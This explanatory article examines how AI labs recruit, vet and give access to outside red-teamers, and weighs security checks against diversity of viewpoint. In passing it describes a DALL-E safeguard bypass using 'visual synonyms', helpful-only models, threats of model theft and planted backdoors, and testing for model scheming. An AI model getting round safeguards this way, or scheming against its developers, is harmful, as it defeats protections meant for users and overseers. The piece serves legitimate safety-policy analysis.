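# Choosing outside red-teamers for unreleased AI models: security vetting and diversity of viewpoint

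## Who tests unreleased models, and why the choice of testers is disputed

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model, often an unfinished version, before the public can use it. Labs, the companies that build the most capable models, do much of this work with their own staff, but they also bring in outside testers, both individuals and organisations. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the use of outside testers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

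Outside testers get access to an unreleased model that rivals would like to copy and criminals would like to use. Labs therefore apply some form of security vetting, which is any check on whether a person can be trusted with sensitive access, from looking at an identity card to a government investigation. Each check shrinks the pool of testers, and if those who remain think much as the lab's own staff do, they may overlook the same flaws.

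### Red-teaming, evaluation and auditing

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its flaws before others do. The "red" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to American simulations of the Soviet Union, and then to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent teams play the attacker against classified systems. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US military also began training officers to question plans that everyone around them had accepted.

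Red-teaming has two senses: attacking a system and challenging its builders' assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have kept the first and largely dropped the second. The difference matters when choosing testers, because skill may be enough to attack a system, but a person who shares the builders' assumptions will struggle to challenge those assumptions.

The usual official definition of AI red-teaming comes from a 2023 US executive order, which Ahmad and colleagues quote: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In one of their examples, red-teamers testing the speech functions of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's own voice. In another, red-teamers got past DALL-E's defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the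 forbidden ones. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's practice, describes the aim as imitating real attacks on whole products, which a benchmark of the model alone cannot do.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, typically by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring the answers automatically. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the first year of the British government's testing institute, compares this with expert red-teaming. Automated evaluations cover many subjects with few resources but do not mirror how people use a model. Expert red-teaming is closer to real use and goes deeper, but it covers fewer subjects, and the institute's experts usually tried each scenario only once. Running and reporting a round of automated tests took one to two weeks, while the most intensive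 tier, which included full expert red-teaming, could take several weeks.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes a finer distinction, between expert probing and "red teaming", a term it reserves for stress tests of particular safeguards. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to run biological scenarios they had devised themselves and to score how much practical help the model gave. The paper classes this as expert probing.

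An audit is broader than any of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a qualified party's systematic examination of what an organisation does, records and claims, to establish whether the claims are accurate and whether the organisation meets the relevant standards. Auditors study governance records and interview staff as well as examining the model. In practice the categories overlap, and *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside companies, describes the boundaries between red-teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred.

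Labs also want different things from outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, lists three functions. First, outsiders can confirm the lab's own work by re-running its tests or by asking whether they measure the right thing. A quiz on pathogens, for instance, may test general microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. Second, outsiders can test robustness by using their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, to see whether the lab's conclusions hold. Third, they can supplement the lab's staff with expertise or working hours it lacks. A fresh outlook is useful for all three, but it matters most in tests of robustness, where a tester who repeats the lab's approach adds almost nothing.

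### Kinds of outside tester

Individual experts are the most familiar kind of outside tester. Some know how to attack AI systems, while others know a field such as medicine, law or the politics of a region. Ahmad and colleagues say a lab can vary the group by profession, education, gender, age, location and language, among other things, and they match the group to the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it put more weight on disinformation and bias in the pictures.

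Testing models is a large part of the work of specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. METR has built sets of tasks to measure how far a model can carry out AI research unaided, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Such groups can get extensive access to models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

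Government institutes, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have national-security knowledge that private groups mostly lack. Assessing how a model might help an attacker often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might take them. UK AISI regards this knowledge as the special contribution of a state-backed tester.

*Reality Check* (2025) describes public red-teaming as an exercise in which members of the general public try a system under controlled conditions, to complement the experts and widen the range of risks tested. The hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest such exercise at the time, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, are another way to recruit many testers.

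The newest kind of outside tester is the embedded assessor, who works inside the lab, on its systems, under agreed limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot, including Apollo Research. Apollo planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### What access lets a tester do

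What a tester can find depends on how much access the lab gives them to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels.

A tester with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to find some jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safeguards) and to observe dangerous abilities. Black-box testing cannot show that a flaw is absent, because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. It has also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

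Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. Testers may see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which lets them estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for one to appear. They may also train the model further on chosen data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. White-box access opens the whole system, including activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result). Researchers have used these tools to find dangerous behaviour that questioning alone had missed.

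Giving testers more access also increases the risk to the lab. An outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its design from its next-word probabilities. White-box access could let a thief recover some of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A lab can lower this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting testers work through an interface, or by having them work at its offices.

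Charnock and colleagues count seeing a model's chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. A lab's statement that outsiders had "black-box access" therefore leaves some doubt about whether they could see the chain of thought.

Testers also need enough time and information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with so little time can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Talking to the lab's staff also helps, because employees tell outside researchers what they are missing, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in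 NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Testers with the same level of access may work with the safeguards on or off. Some receive a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to answer any request, however harmful. This version reveals more about what the model can do. If the public version refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it, and someone may later find a jailbreak that gets past the refusal. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safety training often makes only shallow changes, leaving the harmful abilities accessible.

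A helpful-only model is more dangerous for the same reason. A malicious tester with only black-box access could use it to prepare a cyberattack.

### Two demands on the same person

Labs first want testers who will not leak or steal information or misuse their access. Leaks can expose design secrets, or a working jailbreak before the lab has fixed the vulnerability. An evaluator who works for several labs may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Ahmad and colleagues raise the concern that early access gives testers a head start in their own research or business. Labs respond with confidentiality agreements that limit what testers may say about the model, the test or the findings. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to prove that they can handle sensitive access before they receive it. Charnock and colleagues, however, consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think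 that ordinary safeguards can probably contain the risk.

The public needs testers who will notice problems the lab misses and report them. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, in which close-knit teams suppress doubts and explain away warnings, and to the commercial pressure on a lab's safety staff to approve a release on time. Outside testers at the British and American institutes have found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Labs also acknowledge the need for outsiders, and OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for inviting them.

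A hypothetical case shows how the demands conflict. An American lab must pick twelve people to test a new model, with and without its safeguards, and three hundred apply. The security team decides to admit only citizens who have worked for the government, which leaves forty. The rule is a sensible precaution because former employers have already investigated these applicants, the applicants have experience with secrets, and American courts can reach them if they break their contracts. The chosen twelve, mostly cyber-defence analysts, find two serious ways to extract attack code.

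The rule has also excluded a fraud investigator from Lagos and a Brazilian nurse who answers crisis-line calls. The investigator would have asked for scam messages in Nigerian Pidgin, and the nurse would have asked about overdoses in Portuguese. The safeguards fail in both languages, and users discover this in the week after release. Such a gap is plausible because Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing processes cover only English. The rule may still have prevented a greater loss if one of the other 258 rejected applicants was a thief.

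### Diversity, independence and competence

Complaints about a narrow pool of testers tend to mix three separate things. The first is viewpoint diversity, the differences within a group in training, country, language, experience or assumptions that lead testers to look for different flaws. A brilliant virologist adds little viewpoint diversity to a team of virologists, who may share a blind spot, a flaw that testers of the same kind all tend to miss.

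Independence concerns what testers are free to report. OpenAI's sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and requires testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on the result, but it still has the final say over what testers publish. Brundage and colleagues propose stricter protections, such as compulsory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditing firms.

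Competence is the ability to find a model's flaws. A lack of competence is hard to detect, because when an unskilled tester fails to break a model, the result looks the same as if the model were safe. The Frontier Model Forum says few people combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at drawing out a model's abilities, and Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models improve.

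A tester can have any one of these qualities without the others. A linguist from abroad who signs a strict contract may notice problems that other testers miss but be unable to publish them. A retired weapons scientist who takes no money from the lab may be skilled and free to speak, yet ask the same questions as the lab's own experts. The public dispute over who should test models is partly about outlook. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Such ties may affect what an evaluator looks for and whose approval it seeks, but they do not show that it is unskilled or would leak confidential information.

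Vetting can also affect one quality without changing the others. Checking identity documents need not affect any of them much. A citizenship rule directly reduces diversity. If a contract gives the lab control over publication, the testers are less independent, even if they come from many countries. Requiring government experience may raise competence in cyber-defence and lower it in consumer fraud. Slow vetting can both narrow the pool of testers and weaken their independence, because a lab with one week for outside tests will turn to people it has already approved, and those who hope for another invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

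## How labs recruit and admit outside testers

Before giving outside testers access to an unreleased model, a lab chooses which risks to test, looks for people who know about them, selects some, runs security checks on them and signs contracts. Much of the narrowing of the candidate pool happens before the security checks, when staff list the risks and decide where to look for candidates.

### Choosing the risks

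OpenAI's own teams generally make the first list of areas to test because, according to Ahmad and colleagues, they know how they built the model and have seen the early test results. They also consider which abilities they expect to improve, which kinds of content caused trouble in the past and how people are likely to use the product. For each area, the team ideally starts by asking who might harm whom, and how. In cybersecurity it may ask whether the model helps with targeted phishing, and in law whether it invents citations.

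Outside testers can refine or extend the list, but by then it has already influenced who was invited. If no one on staff has considered that the model might give bad advice to tenants facing eviction, the lab won't look for a housing lawyer. Such a lawyer is left out before any vetting begins and will probably never hear that the lab was looking for testers.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A lab that recruits testers to cover those categories will mostly choose biologists and security researchers. Labs may do more than their policies promise, however. OpenAI,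 for instance, gives some testers open-ended instructions.

The same emphasis appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the document in which the lab describes the model's risks and the tests it ran. OpenAI arranged targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology. It also collected comments on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners. Their task was to try the product rather than attack it, though they may well have noticed other problems.

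Companies miss some risks because they are hard to see from the inside. Practitioners in China told Ren, Cheon and Li, in interviews for *Organization Matters*, about subtle dangers to vulnerable users that were discovered only after release. The paper attributes the late discovery partly to red-teaming that pays too little attention to the people who will use the system.

### Finding candidates

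A lab can write to people whose work its staff already know. OpenAI did much the same for GPT-4. From August 2022 it approached researchers and professionals in fields such as chemistry, law, education and disinformation, and more than 50 experts took part. OpenAI chose them for their earlier research or experience in the risk areas.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 System Card* that its outside testers leaned towards people with a great deal of higher education or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought this had probably influenced how the testers interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It added that its way of recruiting testers favours the risks that academics and AI firms already have in mind.

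There were exceptions, including José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, and Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher who used English and Farsi to look for gender, racial and religious bias (Financial Times, 2023). Both were researchers, however, so they widened the range of countries and languages more than the range of professions. OpenAI attributed the lean toward people with degrees to its selection rule. Selecting for previous research on a risk will mostly bring in such people, whatever security checks follow.

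In 2023 OpenAI tried an open call. Experts from around the world could apply to its Red Teaming Network, a standing list of people the company could call on, until 1 December of that year. The criteria included:

- proven expertise or experience in a relevant field
- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- fluency in more than one language

OpenAI also wanted people from under-represented groups and many parts of the world. It did not require technical ability or experience with AI, and a member might give as little as five hours a year.

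In theory, these criteria would admit many people whom the GPT-4 approach missed, but two of them could still narrow the range of opinion. A test of passion for AI safety may put off a sociologist who thinks labs exaggerate the dangers of AI, though such a person might look for problems that other testers don't. A strict reading of "no conflicts of interest" could exclude people who build products on rival models and know from daily work how such models fail.

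Membership did not guarantee any testing work. OpenAI chose members for each project according to fit, and said it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns.

By 2024 the group of testers was more varied. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outsiders tested the model, and that they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The card lists the same 26 fields of expertise, in the same order, as the call for the Red Teaming Network, which suggests that many of the testers came through it. The language and country totals are only a rough guide to viewpoint diversity, because one bilingual tester can add a language to the count, and someone with a "background" in a country could have grown up there but worked elsewhere. The two cards describe recruitment from 2022 to 2024, and OpenAI's practice may have changed since.

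Labs also recruit through organisations, which decide who does the work. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (May 2026) sets out agreements with the American and British government institutes. Microsoft and its American partners plan to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. To take part in such an arrangement, a freelance tester needs a job or contract with one of the institutes, which choose and vet people by their own rules.

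### Scoring strangers

An open call can bring in more applicants than a small team can interview. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dealt with 800 applications. It wanted people to attack prototype filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most participants came through a page on Anthropic's public website, and the programme ran on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform.

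The form asked about jailbreaking experience and included some open-ended questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers, about half the applicants. It invited 405 people, all but six of them through this process. Only about 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. The rest, more than half of those invited, did little or no testing.

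An effort score based on written answers favours people who write at length and with care. Such answers may be a sign of persistence, but a skilled attacker who answers in two lines would lose marks, and someone writing in a third language might too. The skill score should help people who have jailbroken models before, as most of those invited had. It would be less help to a toxicologist who has never attacked a model but would recognise a dangerous answer at once.

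Ethics is the hardest of the three to judge from a form. A dishonest applicant can write what the lab wants to read, perhaps with another AI model's help, while a candid applicant who admits to having once broken a company's rules to expose a flaw may score worse. The score therefore measures how well people write about good conduct, which is weak evidence of how they will behave once they have a working jailbreak.

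Anthropic trained Claude to behave as the company thinks an assistant should, so using Claude to score applicants may have favored those who reason about ethics as the company does. This is conjecture, but Anthropic could check it by admitting some low scorers at random and comparing their findings with those of the other testers.

The method has advantages over personal referral. One scorer rated everyone who filled in the form on the same scale, and people without connections had a chance of getting in. Those admitted included academic researchers, university professors, experienced contractors and motivated newcomers.

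*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes later work in which Anthropic largely kept the same testing procedure. The researchers left out of their query count any users whose requests the filters had refused 5% of the time or less, because they might have been using the programme for something other than red-teaming. A lab therefore can't be sure what a tester wants access for, even after selecting them.

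Microsoft has avoided part of this problem by going to institutions. In July 2026, its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the red team's External Red Team Alliance, which has given money to 18 university labs on six continents with no set deliverables. The sums are modest. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that her lab at the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reported the same amount for its Alignment Research Group.

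The alliance's second part is a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's red-teaming directly. Microsoft wants regional experts and people who know particular languages, cultures or kinds of attack that its own staff may not cover. It describes direct participation in red-teaming only for this network, so "six continents" refers to where the research money went and doesn't show where the people testing Microsoft's models live.

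OpenAI's 2023 call invited individuals to apply, while Microsoft's gifts went to established university groups. A university has already hired its researchers and can vouch for them, so the company has less checking to do. Experts without an institution are left out unless they come in through the specialist network. University researchers may also have ties to the labs. Sam Bowman, a leader of the NYU group, also co-wrote Anthropic's paper on Constitutional Classifiers.

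### Checks, contracts and permission

A candidate the lab wants must still pass its checks and sign its contract. OpenAI told applicants to its network that they would test under a confidentiality agreement and that their work might stay secret indefinitely. Such terms can exclude people who have passed every earlier stage, such as doctoral students who need to publish or hospital staff whose employer won't let them sign.

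Labs also vet people for access to released models. Anthropic gives only vetted individuals and organisations direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than the general version. Such programmes give a lab a list of people it has already checked, which it could easily use when it next needs testers quickly.

A lab does not always decide alone who gets access to a new model. OpenAI limited the first launch of GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations approved by the US government, at the government's request, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. This was early access for users, not a round of testing, but a government could also decide who tests a model in the same way.

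A lab can exclude even a government institute from pre-release testing. Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, although the institute had tested Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had recently paused some outside cyber evaluations after an incident partly caused by failures in security controls. eWeek could not say why the lab treated the two models differently.

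### From first login to report

The lab decides which version of the model a tester sees. Ahmad and colleagues explain that a version without safeguards reveals more but may be awkward to use. Its faults may also disappear before release. A nearly finished version better shows what the public will use, but leaves the lab less time to change it.

For GPT-4o, OpenAI used more outside testers as the model matured. Ten worked on the earliest versions, 30 on versions with early safeguards, and 65 in each of the last two phases. Starting small makes sense for security, since fewer people can leak an unfinished model. But it also means that most of the testers' 45 languages were probably not represented until OpenAI had begun adding safeguards.

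The interface favours some testers over others. Direct access through code lets a tester run thousands of prompts but is little use to someone who can't program. A chat window suits open-ended exploration, while a form for labelling data steers everyone towards the same narrow task. OpenAI has used all three.

Testers usually record their findings in a set format, with the prompt, the model's answer, a category and a severity rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they either write a new one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues admit that testers and staff may disagree about what is acceptable.

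Labs may exclude findings at this stage as well as people. Anthropic received 113 reports in the Constitutional Classifiers programme and used 85 in its main analysis. It excluded 17 as not applicable, nine because they attacked the wrong subject, and two because the testers had sent in newer versions. This sorting was reasonable because the programme asked for answers to ten fixed questions, but testers who found a different kind of flaw had little reason to pursue it.

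The choice of testers can also affect later models. OpenAI builds automated tests from testers' prompts, and it can easily repeat these tests on each new version. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 generate more examples from red-teamers' prompts. If no tester asks about a certain harm, the automated test may well omit it too. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) noted that automated attackers often repeated known strategies, so automation did not remove this problem at the time. The company has since automated far more. For GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search for jailbreaks that work across many requests, and still brought in outside testers to find gaps.

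Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that external red-teaming takes a lot of money and staff time, which puts it beyond some smaller organisations, and that its findings go out of date as the model changes. They add that the work can harm testers, who have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, and they consider this especially worrying for people from marginalised groups. The testers best placed to recognise an insult or a threat may therefore have the most reason to leave. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

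### How long testers get

Testing windows in 2025 and 2026 ranged from a few days to several weeks. The table gives some of the published figures collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked a sample by hand. SecureBio, in the last row, tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
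|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many labs publish no figure, so these cases may not be typical. GPT-5's three weeks contain only about 15 business days, and the other cases fall well short of the European code's 20.

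Even experienced testers can have too little time to assess a model before launch. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, with the launch due on 5 February. It declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Timing can also prevent testers from checking the final version. UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which left the public relying on OpenAI's own tests.

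Newcomers fare even worse. Suppose a lab allows eight days, and a nurse who has never worked with it needs an identity check, a conflict-of-interest form, a contract that her employer's lawyers want to read, and an account. If all this takes a week, she has one day left and will spend much of it learning the interface. An organisation with a signed contract and ready-made tests can use all eight days. With so little time, even a recruiter who had no preference for familiar people would end up choosing them.

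Recruiting and vetting outside testers is slow, so a lab can do both before it has a model to test. OpenAI gave this as a purpose of its red-teaming network, which was meant to replace one-off selection before each major release. If a lab fills its list of approved testers with people it has used before, it will be able to start testing quickly but won't gain new viewpoints.

### What labs disclose about their choices

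Outsiders can check very little of this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, used published documents and companies' survey answers to compare what the companies had disclosed about outside testing by late 2025. Its entries for four of the labs follow.

| Lab and model | Outside testers | Stated basis for choosing them | Longest access for one tester |
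|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | None given | None given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed civil-society and commercial organisations | Expertise in the subject | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No information | No information | No information |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | None given | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 |

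Meta's entries are blank because the institute found no disclosure, but Meta may have used outside testers without saying so. Google DeepMind gives a reason for its choice of testers but does not name them. Anthropic and OpenAI name the organisations, but give a fuller account of selection only in documents about particular programmes, such as OpenAI's 2023 call and Anthropic's figures for Constitutional Classifiers. The comparison does not show how many candidates any of the four labs turned down for a model, or why.

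Testers' names are more useful to outsiders than a general statement about expertise, because outsiders can use them to check whether the testers are independent. OpenAI's list for GPT-5 includes Microsoft's red team, and miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent third party. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can check the independence of Gemini 2.5 Pro's testers in this way.

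## What security vetting prevents, and whom it keeps out

Security vetting examines people, so it works best against harms that depend on a person's character, such as theft by a dishonest tester. It is less effective against carelessness, though an honest tester who leaves a password where a thief will find it can do as much damage. Many recorded leaks and accidents were due more to weak systems than to anyone's character.

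### Threats from people and threats from systems

In late 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held three workshops on what can go wrong when outsiders test a closed model. The resulting report draws on 39 experts, some of them from AI labs. Google, which has models of its own to protect, supported the work. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out seven categories of risk:

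- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, by taking its weights or by training an imitation on its answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the lab's training methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
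- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an intruder gets hold of a tester's login.
- Access persistence: a tester's access stays open after the work has ended, and someone exploits it.

They treat an eighth heading, weaponisation, as a possible result of the others. It covers using a model to do real harm, such as a cyberattack.

Theft, reconstruction, manipulation and weaponisation usually require someone with bad intent, who could be the tester or a stranger using the tester's account. Accidental exposure can happen without any bad intent. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts are mainly failures of systems, since an honest tester can still fall for a fake login page, and closing old accounts is largely the lab's job. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because testers are there to find them. The danger depends on what a tester does with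 a jailbreak afterwards, and therefore on the tester's character.

In their report, Hurel and colleagues recommend screening people only to guard against theft and weaponisation. For stolen logins, they suggest hardware keys and extra login steps, and for forgotten accounts, they suggest credentials that expire automatically. For accidental exposure, they list staff training and secure environments for handling material.

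In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe twelve ways a remote test could go wrong. They rate each from 1 to 5 on the attacker's resources and on how far the threat depends on someone's intent. A government spying campaign scores 5 on both. A rogue contractor scores 5 for intent but only 1 for resources, because a person who already has access needs little else. An access key that someone posts online by accident scores 1 on both. The rogue contractor is the only one of the twelve cases in which a trusted person sets out to do harm. The cases are illustrations and don't show how often testers steal.

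The possible damage also depends on a tester's access, so Hurel and colleagues rate each risk for each kind of access. The table regroups their ratings and omits combinations they marked as not applicable.

| What the tester can reach | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Jailbreak | Theft, weaponisation, stolen login, lingering access | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
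| Model internals, to read | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, stolen login | None |
| Model internals, to change | Manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen login | None |
| Settings | None | Jailbreak, accidental exposure, stolen login, lingering access | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen login | Jailbreak |
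| Earlier test results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, stolen login | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Connected tools | Lingering access | Jailbreak | None |
| Computing hardware | Stolen login, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak |

A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access, not that a tester is likely to attempt it. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and admit that some threats are still hypothetical.

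Stolen logins are a medium or high risk in seven of the table's eight rows, and accidental exposure is a high risk in three. Character checks do little about either. Jailbreaking is the only high risk for a tester who just types questions and reads answers, which is a reason to vet that tester more lightly than one who can read or change the weights. But the table has a single row for this kind of access, whether or not the model's safeguards are on, and a malicious tester could do far more with them off.

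### From identity check to clearance

An identity check, the lightest form of vetting, confirms that applicants are who they claim to be. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name and easier for the lab to trace a leak. The check does not show what applicants intend to do. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme launched in February 2026, combines identity with other signs of trust to decide which security researchers may use more permissive models.

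In a background check, the lab or a hired firm may look at an applicant's criminal record, qualifications, former employers, any work for a rival, and whether they appear on sanctions lists. This can expose a false CV or an undisclosed job with a competitor, but it will miss anyone who has not yet done anything wrong. Checks are also easier in countries with good public records, so an honest applicant from elsewhere may look suspicious merely because the search finds nothing.

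A confidentiality agreement deters testers from talking but does not screen them. It works best on people with a career or money to lose in a country where the lab can sue. Tlaie and Farrell recommend clear penalties and time limits, along with training in how to handle sensitive material. They add that such contracts should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. Applicants for a US top-secret clearance report their homes, jobs, finances and foreign contacts over several years. Investigators check the records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then weigh the results against 13 published guidelines and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant. A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each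 applicant for work that requires a clearance, so a lab can't use the process just to reassure itself about a promising outsider.

Testers need security clearance when the test itself contains secrets. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are right, and many of the right answers are classified. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, whoever produces it, so even the record of such a test may need protection.

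Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

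After a year of testing by NNSA staff, the agency and Anthropic began to work on defences. NNSA gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency prepared the list at a level of security classification that allowed the company's own team to see it. The team used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations, and Anthropic has since applied it to real Claude traffic. Early data suggested that it worked well.

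Uncleared outsiders could not have done this work and cannot check it, because they have no access to the information it depended on. If the agency's testers share a blind spot, only another cleared group could notice it. However, most of what a lab needs to test involves no state secrets. For example, a nurse needs no clearance to ask a model in Portuguese about overdoses.

### Leaks and accidents on record

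In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, published a web page that let anyone use it. They objected to doing what they saw as unpaid testing and publicity for a wealthy company, and to having to get OpenAI's approval before sharing each video. OpenAI suspended early access within hours.

A criminal-record check would have found nothing useful about these artists, who were protesting in public rather than stealing. A loyalty test might have kept them out, but it would also have excluded critics with useful things to tell the company. Better pay and more freedom to publish would probably have done more to prevent the leak. The damage was small because the artists could use Sora only through OpenAI's servers, so the company could cut off their access.

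Meta had no way to cut off access when it distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and attribute it to weak restrictions on the software and data. Stricter selection might have excluded whoever passed the files on. But anyone with a full copy can leak it, and the lab can never take it back, so the decision to hand over the weights mattered more than the choice of any one researcher.

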